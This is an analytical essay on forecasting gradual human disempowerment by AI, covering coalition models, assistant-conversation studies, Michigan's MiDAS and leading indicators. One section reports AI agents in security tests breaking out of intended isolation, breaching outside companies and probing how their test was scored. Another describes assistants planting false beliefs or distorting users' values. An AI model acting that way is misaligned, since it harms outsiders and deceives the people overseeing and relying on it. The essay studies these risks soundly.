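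The count can also overstate the loss of control. Two AI systems that vote exactly as the town's residents instruct would not take control from anyone, even though nine of the ten trios would include at least one of them. So a fall from ten trios without an AI member to one is a reason to ask how the AI members choose their votes and who can change that.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This need not be sinister, since a jury of twelve that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors. The end state becomes alarming if the coalition consists of AI systems, or of a few people who command them, and nobody outside it can change the rules.

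In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take control back from AI. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give it up. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be complicated and expensive. None of these reasons applied to Robodebt, because ministers could end it with an instruction and staff had investigated such discrepancies themselves before. The third partly applies to Horizon, which the Post Office has found very hard to replace, but Parliament and the courts could still overrule its results.

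The coalition model therefore classifies Robodebt very differently than a count of victims would. The scheme reduced human involvement in individual decisions, because officers no longer checked each mismatch before the department claimed a debt. But only human ministers and officials could decide whether the scheme should continue, and no program had a vote in 2019 any more than in 2014.

### Control over the agenda

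A committee may keep all ten of its human trios and still have little control if an AI system prepares the options. Suppose a town receives 200 proposals for an empty site and uses software to pick three for its five-member committee. The members debate, and a human majority chooses. If the software left out the proposal that most of them would have liked best, they won't be able to tell from the vote. Boudreaux calls this kind of control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options they never saw.

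Even the order in which members consider the options can determine the result. Suppose the three proposals are a library, a pool and a park, and the members rank them as follows:

- two members prefer the library to the pool and the pool to the park
- two members prefer the pool to the park and the park to the library
- one member prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool

The library would beat the pool by three votes to two, the pool would beat the park by four to one, and the park would beat the library by three to two, so each proposal loses to one of the others. If the committee first votes between the library and the pool, the park wins in the end. If it starts with the pool and the park, the library wins. If it starts with the park and the library, the pool wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results, if members vote for what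 they prefer at each stage and don't plan ahead.

A human majority backs every one of these decisions, so the number and make-up of the decisive trios never change. Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control among their pathways, but a researcher would have to look for it another way, for example by giving some of the 197 rejected proposals to a second committee and seeing whether its members prefer one of them to the winner.

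People had this kind of power long before AI. Clerks draft shortlists and party leaders decide which bills come to a vote, and members who dislike the result can demand a different list. A committee whose members can still read the rejected proposals has lost less control than one that receives more proposals than anyone could read. But Boudreaux describes a gradual loss of control, in which each shortlist feels like a convenience because it saves time. If he is right, people who lose control this way will have nothing to complain about, so a record of algorithmic harms will not include their cases.

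### What happens to one person in a conversation

The best measurements of disempowerment so far concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and described three kinds of situational disempowerment. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An assistant might give her a false belief by persuading her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her values by pressing her into putting economic needs above wildlife, or distort her actions by drafting a public comment for her that misstates her view.

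The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For false beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild potential, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's. That is a fairly loose standard with only four levels, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

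They found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

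Actual disempowerment was harder to detect, because a user has to reveal it in the same conversation. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message never return to tell the assistant. They calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users, so this figure is more an illustration of scale than an estimate.

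Disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took place over several months, and the researchers don't think the releases alone can explain it.

They consider several other causes of the increase. Users talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics doesn't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, because better models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints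 about simple errors. If those complaints stop, only 500 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share doubles from 1% to 2% even though the number of worrying conversations is still 10. The researchers think several of these causes probably acted together.

Users gave flagged conversations unusually high approval, even when they had actually come to believe something false. When they had acted on advice and regretted it, approval was well below average. People can therefore penalise an assistant for a harm they notice, but approval offers little protection against a false belief, because it seems true to the person who holds it.

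The team tested whether training an assistant on such ratings would make the problem worse. They used a preference model, which is software that companies use in training to predict which answers people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, which suggests that training towards this preference model would not have caused the problem or cured it.

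Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their measure differs from the structural one. A prisoner who cannot leave his cell can still be fully empowered in their situational sense if he understands his circumstances and acts on his values. Likewise, the citizens of a fully automated state might see clearly that they had no influence, and so would not count as situationally disempowered. The two measures also differ on lost skills. In the study's terms, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no less empowered. But whether anyone still knows how to do a system's work could matter a great deal for collective control when a society wants to switch that system off.

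Sharma and colleagues suggest how situational disempowerment, which affects individuals, could contribute to the structural kind. They argue that teams of people and AI could outcompete others even when the teams' work departs from human values, and they expect people to face such teams before they face AI systems that work alone. Situational disempowerment could therefore add to structural disempowerment while people still held all the jobs. Sharma and colleagues don't test this, and they add that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could also happen without much situational disempowerment.

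Their forest example suggests a way to test part of it. Imagine that 5,000 residents ask the same assistant to write to the council about the project. The council has only human members, and every letter carries a resident's name. A researcher could interview a random sample of the residents and compare their views with their letters. If the errors in the letters were random, the council would still get a roughly accurate picture of opinion in the town. But if most of the errors leaned the same way, the assistant would have changed that picture, even though few residents had noticed anything wrong with their own letter.

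## What can narrow tools tell us about general agents?

Most of the well-documented harms came from narrow tools. Robodebt averaged incomes and Horizon kept branch accounts, and neither could have taken over the other work of a welfare department or a post office. The disempowerment argument is about AI that could take over such work. Citing these tools as a warning about general agents is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on which features the tools and the agents share.

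### How an analogy supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in the kind of two-column table that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. One column is for the Earth, the source of the analogy, and the other is for Mars, the target.

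The known similarities between source and target are called the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. For Reid, life was one of these. (Hesse's terms go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes.) Someone who argues by analogy predicts that the target will turn out to share some neutral feature.

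The prediction can fail even if the analogy has worked well before. Niels Bohr's model of the atom succeeded early on with hydrogen, which has one electron. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one, the similarities they had not yet tested turned out not to hold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Counting similarities is a poor test of an analogy. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines, but nobody expects lines of one length to gather in groups as swans of one colour do. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the predicted one in the source. She also ruled out analogies in which source and target differ in some essential causal respect. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid, and on her view they had to drop the analogy when they discovered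 that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Both conditions are probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, without knowing what connected them. The philosopher Paul Bartha requires only that the two cases have no critical difference, meaning one that breaks the connection on which a particular conclusion depends. A difference between narrow tools and general agents can therefore undermine one prediction without affecting another.

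### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

It is hard to know whether a difference is critical when the target is difficult to study. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Testing aflatoxins on volunteers to settle the question would have been unethical.

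Researchers instead compared how mice, rats and humans break the poison down. As Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore a better guide than mice to how the poison affects people.

Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) explains why the researchers did not have to check every stage in humans. They could focus on the stages where species were likely to differ, especially a late bottleneck through which any effect on the outcome must pass. If exposure also changes what happens at the bottleneck in people, the earlier stages must be similar enough. This matters because of what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. If researchers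 had to know the whole mechanism in humans before they could trust results from rats, they would not need those results.

The disempowerment argument also involves a chain of steps. An institution adopts an AI system, the system takes over work that people did, the institution needs those people less, they lose influence over it, and it stops serving them. People lose their implicit influence only if the institution needs them less, so evidence that a narrow tool reduced this need supports the argument more than evidence that an institution bought the tool or that the tool hurt someone.

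Steel's book contains such a case, though he uses it for another purpose. The anthropologist James Scott studied a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Poorer villagers' wages suffered, as did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that landowners had used to secure reliable workers.

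The harvester was a very narrow tool, yet it weakened the influence labourers had from being needed. The case therefore supports the mechanism behind the disempowerment argument, but it doesn't show that people would lose influence more generally, because a harvester can replace labourers only in the field. Steel cites the village to show that an intervention can change the structure of a system, so that rules that held before no longer hold. This is a reason to doubt any forecast about general agents that relies on how institutions behaved when they had only narrow tools.

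Khosrowi also objects that people had already eaten aflatoxins when the researchers began, so there were human cases to explain. He contrasts this with predicting the effect of something the target population has never experienced. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do the same in another where nobody has received them. Statistics from the second region can't show whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing.

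No country's institutions run on general agents, so a country where they did would be like the second region. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism separately, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a net. Researchers could likewise test agents on each part of an official's job and ask managers which posts they would leave empty. The researchers would need to check the answers, because managers may not know what they would do or may have reasons to mislead.

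### Michigan's fraud detector

The US state of Michigan provides a well-documented example of a narrow tool that did its job badly. In 2013, its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check who was eligible for benefits and to catch fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

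According to Carr, it wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state stopped their benefits and seized wages and tax refunds, and some of them lost their homes. When their lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could offer any evidence. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the victims.

The 93% error rate that Carr and many other accounts of the case report seems to come from an unfinished review. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that the agency had checked 22,427 of 53,633 computer-made findings and confirmed fraud in 1,462. The agency later completed a review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85% for the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided.

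Together with the headline's 70%, this implies that the agency also reversed roughly two-fifths of the other 22,589 findings, in which its staff had presumably taken some part. That is a terrible record for people too, but the staff may have been relying on what MiDAS showed them, so we can't tell how well they would have done without the system.

It is less clear whether MiDAS put people out of work. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, the year before MiDAS launched. But at the time, the state blamed lower federal funding and said that caseloads had halved since 2009, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). The workers due to leave included 179 temporary staff hired to deal with the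 recession. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence that software took people's jobs, although MiDAS may have made it easier for the agency not to hire again when the errors appeared.

However, MiDAS took over decisions even though it got most of them wrong. An institution can hand work to a bad program if the mistakes harm someone else. In Michigan, they harmed claimants, who had no other unemployment agency to turn to. Hammer Co., the imaginary firm in the CBS News story, would soon lose its customers if its robots made broken hammers. Competition therefore gives firms some protection against incompetent replacements but not against competent ones.

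### The assumption that AI works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of MiDAS and argues that people on every side of the debate about AI take for granted that it works. Companies assume this in their advertising, and critics repeat the advertising when they warn of perfect surveillance or irresistible propaganda. Raji and colleagues write that anyone who thinks AI will work too well must first suppose "that it works at all". They adopt the term "wishful worries" for fears that depend on this assumption, and they count the fear of losing control to a highly intelligent machine as an "extremely premature" example.

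"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts failures from 283 cases in the AIAAIC catalogue into four groups. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality in a face. Others are badly engineered, break down in conditions their makers did not foresee, or never had the abilities the seller claimed. ScaleFactor, for example, sold small businesses software that it said could do their accounts. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers had to rehire accountants to correct it. The company's marketing was therefore poor evidence that software was replacing accountants.

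Raji and colleagues chose their 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the cases can't show how often AI fails. Their judgment about loss of control dates from 2022 and needs to be checked against newer systems. But they are right that an AI system would have to be competent for humans to lose control to it. Most of the best-known harms came from systems that weren't competent, which is the most important difference between those harms and loss of control.

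Two of Raji and colleagues' cases are more relevant to the argument than most because an institution acted on a system that its own staff could not assess, which reduces people's control whether or not the system is accurate. In Idaho, officials who heard appeals against a formula for disability support felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating and classed 58% of 58,459 English tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it had nobody who could check the method. The loss of control in Idaho was not permanent, because a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which revealed its flaws.

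### Five properties compared

The table applies Hesse's terms to the properties that matter most for the disempowerment argument.

| Property | Narrow tools | General agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Often poor in the best-known cases | Strong on some difficult tasks, unreliable on others | Partly |
| Range of tasks replaced | One task, while people do the work around it | Many kinds of work, potentially including the work around a task | No (negative analogy) |
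| Pursuit of goals | A fixed calculation | Plans over many steps, which may take a route nobody approved | No (negative analogy) |
| Ease of withdrawal | Quick to overrule, sometimes slow to replace | Unknown where agents do most of an institution's work | Unknown (neutral analogy) |
| The institution's motive to adopt | Lower costs, speed and extra revenue | The same, often with pressure from competitors | Yes (positive analogy) |

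The motives for adopting MiDAS apply to general agents better than other parts of the case do. Michigan wanted to save money and work faster, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same motives to drive the adoption of more capable AI. They add that firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, run it without rest, and avoid the minimum wages and social security contributions that human staff require. MiDAS is therefore reasonable evidence that some institutions will adopt agents before anyone has tested them properly, but we can infer little from it about what will happen if the agents work well.

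The record of narrow tools could mislead us about what happens as software takes on a wider range of tasks. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, a calculator does the sum, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Suppose that processing a benefit claim involves ten tasks of equal length. When software does five of them, each clerk can process twice as many claims as before, and when it does nine, ten times as many. If the number of claims stays the same, the agency now needs only a tenth of its clerks, but they can still bring it to a halt by going on strike. When software takes over the tenth task, the agency no longer needs any clerks.

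Someone who had watched the first nine steps would have seen each remaining clerk become more productive, with no warning of the last step. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The model shows that partial automation can go well and still be followed by a bad result, but not that machines will ever reach the last tasks.

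Agents can fail in more varied ways than narrow tools because they pursue goals. MiDAS could make a false accusation, which the agency's procedures turned into a seized tax refund. What an agent can do depends on the accounts and programs its user has connected to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that made unintended changes to its user's computer and left it unusable. The paper traces such incidents to three sources: how developers built the agent, the situation in which someone used it, and errors in how it interpreted information or chose an action. Investigators need the agent's activity logs to tell these sources apart. Public databases rarely contain these logs, so the record of agent failures is even thinner than the record for narrow tools.

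It is harder to judge how easily such tools can be withdrawn, because the evidence from MiDAS is mixed. The agency changed its practice in 2015 after years of criticism, according to Carr, but it kept the system. When the pandemic struck in 2020, MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which held up payments for weeks or months. Bridge Michigan reports that officials had known for years that the system was faulty. Some of the flags may have been right, but there were far more than the agency could check quickly. The agency did not begin installing a successor until 2023, as it announced in *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023).

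Replacing one general agent with another could be easier than this, because the new one could read the same files and follow the same written instructions. Returning the work to people could be much harder if nobody had done it for ten years. An institution might therefore be able to change suppliers but not do without AI, and we can't tell from narrow tools how likely that is.

### Fewer errors and fewer people

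If competence improves, the harms in today's scandals should become rarer while displacement grows. For example, an agency might decide 100,000 claims a year with a program that gets 20% of them wrong. If each caseworker can find and correct 500 mistakes a year, the agency needs 40 caseworkers. With a better program that gets only 1% wrong, mistakes fall from 20,000 a year to 1,000, and the agency needs only two.

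Claimants are much better off, and journalists would find little to report. But the agency used to have 40 people who knew how to judge a claim, and now it has two. A strike by the 40 would have left a fifth of all claimants with a wrong decision, while a strike by the two would leave only 1% with one. A forecaster who looked only at the old program would have overestimated the harm from errors and underestimated the loss of human influence.

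Michigan's false accusations gave thousands of people a reason to sue, and the lawsuits exposed how the agency made its decisions. A program that is right 99% of the time provokes far fewer lawsuits, so an agency may hand over just as many decisions to it with less resistance and scrutiny.

More competence doesn't have to lead to this result. The agency could use the savings to keep some of the 40 and have them decide a random sample of claims without the program, which would preserve their skills and reveal the program's mistakes. It might also spend the money on work it never had time for, such as helping claimants find jobs. We can't tell from the scandals which of these an agency would choose, because the agencies involved didn't yet have a program good enough to give them the choice.

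General agents will not eliminate all harm from errors either. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies Raji and colleagues' analysis to general-purpose AI, and warns that faults may appear only in real use, so even informative tests can miss them. A rare error could also do more damage than a common one if people have stopped checking.

### What agents had shown by late 2026

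General agents are now on sale, so researchers can study some things about them directly instead of inferring everything from older software. In Khosrowi's terms, part of the target has experienced the cause. At the power company AES, agents already do some of the auditing, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

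The gap in competence has narrowed greatly but unevenly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents could by then do long stretches of skilled work and still needed someone to judge the outcome. The gap in the range of work has narrowed less, since AES still has auditors and no known government or large company runs without people.

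The most dramatic evidence about agents in 2026 came from AI companies' own safety tests and training. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

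METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites.

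These incidents weaken the claim that fears about control are premature because AI doesn't work. Unlike MiDAS, the agents did damage because they were good at something difficult, breaking into a company's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. The incidents are direct evidence that developers could not reliably keep particular systems within the limits they had set, and OpenAI took a week to find out what had happened.

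The break-ins are much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment. Nobody lost a job or a vote because of them, and no institution came to need people less. People at the companies noticed the attacks and contained the agents, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Gradual disempowerment could also happen with agents that always obeyed their owners, because they could still replace workers, officials and soldiers. Disobedient agents might even slow it down by frightening institutions into keeping their staff.

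Supervision provides an indirect connection. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely. An investigator who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 146 eight-hour days. A company with many thousands of agents would probably have other AI systems do most of this reading. If those systems' reports were good, the company would have little reason to train people to check the agents without them.

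## Which present trends could warn of disempowerment in advance?

Better software can reduce both injuries and human influence, so early warning of disempowerment has to come from something other than injuries. It requires a leading indicator, which is a measurable trend that changes before the outcome and would behave differently if the outcome were not coming. For example, builders apply for permits months before they start construction, so a fall in permits usually means fewer new houses the following year.

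### Four tests

A trend would have to pass four tests to be a leading indicator of gradual disempowerment.

1. It lies on the proposed mechanism, so it measures how much institutions need people's work and thought, or something close to that.
2. It moves before the outcome. If most citizens found that no vote or strike could change anything, this would confirm disempowerment, but too late to help.
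3. It would look different if the argument were false. If a sceptic expects the same rise, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
4. It has a denominator and a time series. "Software decided 40,000 claims" means little without the total number of claims, and one year's share can't show a trend.

Few measures meet all four criteria. RAND's counts of decisive coalitions bear directly on the mechanism of disempowerment, but no institution publishes them annually. The increases that Sharma and colleagues found come from conversations that users chose to rate, so the mix of conversations in the sample may have changed along with the harm.

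### How chance produces false alarms

Ecologists have looked for early warnings of collapse for decades. As fertiliser slowly builds up in a lake, for example, the lake should recover more slowly from each disturbance. Its measurements should then swing more widely (rising variance), and each should resemble the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation). Researchers have often tested these two signals on historical records of ecosystems and climates that changed suddenly.

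Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how such tests can give false warnings. They simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards the threshold, but 266 collapsed by chance. Just before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the simulated populations in general to show rising variance and autocorrelation. A population that crosses the threshold by chance has to do so quickly, before it recovers, and its rapid decline looks like a trend.

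The title refers to a mistake in a Californian criminal case. A prosecution expert calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But among millions of people, several innocent ones might match. Similarly, a stable population rarely collapses, but someone who searches the records for collapses will find the rare cases in which a stable one did.

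Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 public agencies will lose the ability to work without AI. A warning sign, such as several senior staff resigning in one year, appears at 80% of those 20 and at 10% of the other 980. A researcher who studies only the 20 will find the sign at 16 of them and may recommend that every government watch for it. But the sign also appears at 98 agencies that go on to hire new people and recover, so only 14% of the warnings are correct. Geddes found the same error, selecting cases by their outcome, in studies of economic growth. Collecting long records from the failed agencies would not correct it.

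Early warning signals have performed poorly in tests that include cases where no abrupt change followed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most of the signals predicted no better than chance. Financial markets are a closer comparison because they consist of people. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of market crashes, found a strong rise in variability before every known crash in its data, but also before seven periods without a crash.

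A system can also collapse without the usual warning signals. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows this in fairly simple ecological models. Stable indicators are therefore weak evidence of safety unless researchers understand the mechanism well enough to say which measurement should change beforehand.

Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a method that fitted a specific model of deterioration to the data. It raised no false alarm in any of the 266 cases, though they warn that it isn't immune to the problem. Still, a forecaster who specifies beforehand which link in the disempowerment argument should weaken, and how, is less likely to be misled by coincidence than one who watches for anything that looks worrying.

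### The candidates

The grades in this table are judgments about how much each trend could tell a forecaster now.

| Candidate | On the mechanism | Moves early | Different if the argument is false | Denominator and time series | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes | Doubtful | Slightly | Yes, since 1947 in the US | Fair |
| Firms' use of AI | Loosely | Yes | No | Yes, but the question changed in 2025 | Weak |
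| AI research that AI leads | Yes, in one industry | Yes | Slightly | One company, which rates itself | Fair |
| Decisions without human review | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only inside some companies | Fair |
| Ability to work without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whole institutions | Experiments but no regular series | Potentially the best |
| Override rates | Yes | Probably | Only if the error rate is known | No regular public series | Weak alone, good with planted errors |

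The trends with the best statistics are mostly the least informative, because statistical agencies designed them for other purposes.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It should eventually fall a long way if machines replaced people throughout the economy. In the American nonfarm business sector, it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Statisticians often revise these figures. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, so the Bureau must have since raised that figure if 53.0% is the record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in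 third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and reports 49.6%.

Most of the decline came before today's AI. The newsletter Popular Information puts workers' share at 63.9% in early 2000, so they have lost about eleven percentage points since then. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows a fall of 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which means the share was about 53.9% a year earlier. Ten of the eleven points had therefore been lost by autumn 2025. The latest year's fall was about twice the average pace since 2000, but one year is too short to establish a new trend.

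Explanations for the decline in workers' share of US income differ. The economist Robertson blames automation, which he told Fortune (2026) is replacing people "bit by bit". Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) says the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits mostly predate AI, and points to a decade of automation, a pullback in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending.

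The official figures allow a partial check, because labour's share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. Labour cost per unit rose 2.4% over the year while the share fell 1.6%, so prices must have risen by about 4%. Firms might have raised prices because oil cost more or because they faced little competition, and the share would then have fallen with or without AI.

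The warning might also come too late. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow during early automation and collapse later, so pay could look healthy until shortly before people lost their influence. Workers' share of income also doesn't measure how much an institution depends on them. Workers who receive 53% of what a firm produces may still be able to stop all production by going on strike. A steep fall in workers' share concentrated in the firms and occupations that use the most AI would be more worrying than the same fall spread across the economy.

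### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% did between November 2025 and January 2026. By July the share was about 22%, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

The record on this question is short. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

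Adoption rates also depend on what is counted. The 18% figure gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. Weighted by number of employees, the adopters' share was 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared surveys and found that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. All three figures can be right, but none of them measures how much work AI does. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

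Firms' plans predict their later use of AI fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use it within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. Around the turn of 2026, 22% expected to use it within six months, and about that many did. These plans are a good leading indicator of adoption, but adoption is not the same as disempowerment.

The short online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. It points out that if everyone has AI write all their code, people haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many will be glad of the help. A shopkeeper who uses AI to understand a tax form and then contests her bill has gained influence over the state, while a council that uses AI to reject her appeal unread has reduced her influence. The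 Census Bureau's question would count both as AI users.

Firms will probably use more AI in almost any future, including one in which people keep all their influence, so rising adoption could be a false warning of disempowerment. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports a similar problem in other fields, where whole classes of systems always show early warning signals even though no sudden change is coming.

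The way people work with AI could give a partial warning. Anthropic's Economic Index separates conversations in which users learn, revise or ask for feedback from those in which they hand over the task. In one edition, the collaborative kind made up just over half of conversations on Anthropic's consumer website, while automated use dominated among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. This split is useful, but it is an imperfect measure of disempowerment. A student who revises an essay with Claude ten times may still adopt an opinion that isn't hers, while an executive who hands over her expenses may have more time to run the company.

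Mathematical definitions of power don't yet settle the question either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One averages how well a person could do across many possible goals, but it gives a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever she does. It would therefore miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which citizens live comfortably but control nothing. Another measures how strongly a person's actions affect the future, but ignores whether the effects matter to her. The essay on measuring disempowerment gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons, whose holder could change a great deal without knowing how to get what she wants.

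*Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, gathers measures of AI's influence over the economy, culture and social life. Its aim is close to what a forecaster needs, but AI can gain influence without people losing any, as the shopkeeper's case shows. A site like this would be more useful if it paired each measure of AI use with a measure of what people can still check, refuse or do themselves.

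### AI research that AI leads

By Anthropic's own measure, AI's role in the company's research has grown much faster than firms' use of AI. Anthropic grades work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of AI research and development at that level grew from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work reached level 5.

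凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. This sample gives the measure a proper denominator. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude decided the levels. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and is using its own product to grade that product's work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that the industry has no standard method.

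Part of the jump may also come from sorting tasks into levels. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task when it does more than half of the work. If its share of the work in a quarter of all tasks grows from 45% to 55%, the proportion of tasks it leads rises from zero to 25%, but its share of all the work grows by only 2.5 percentage points.

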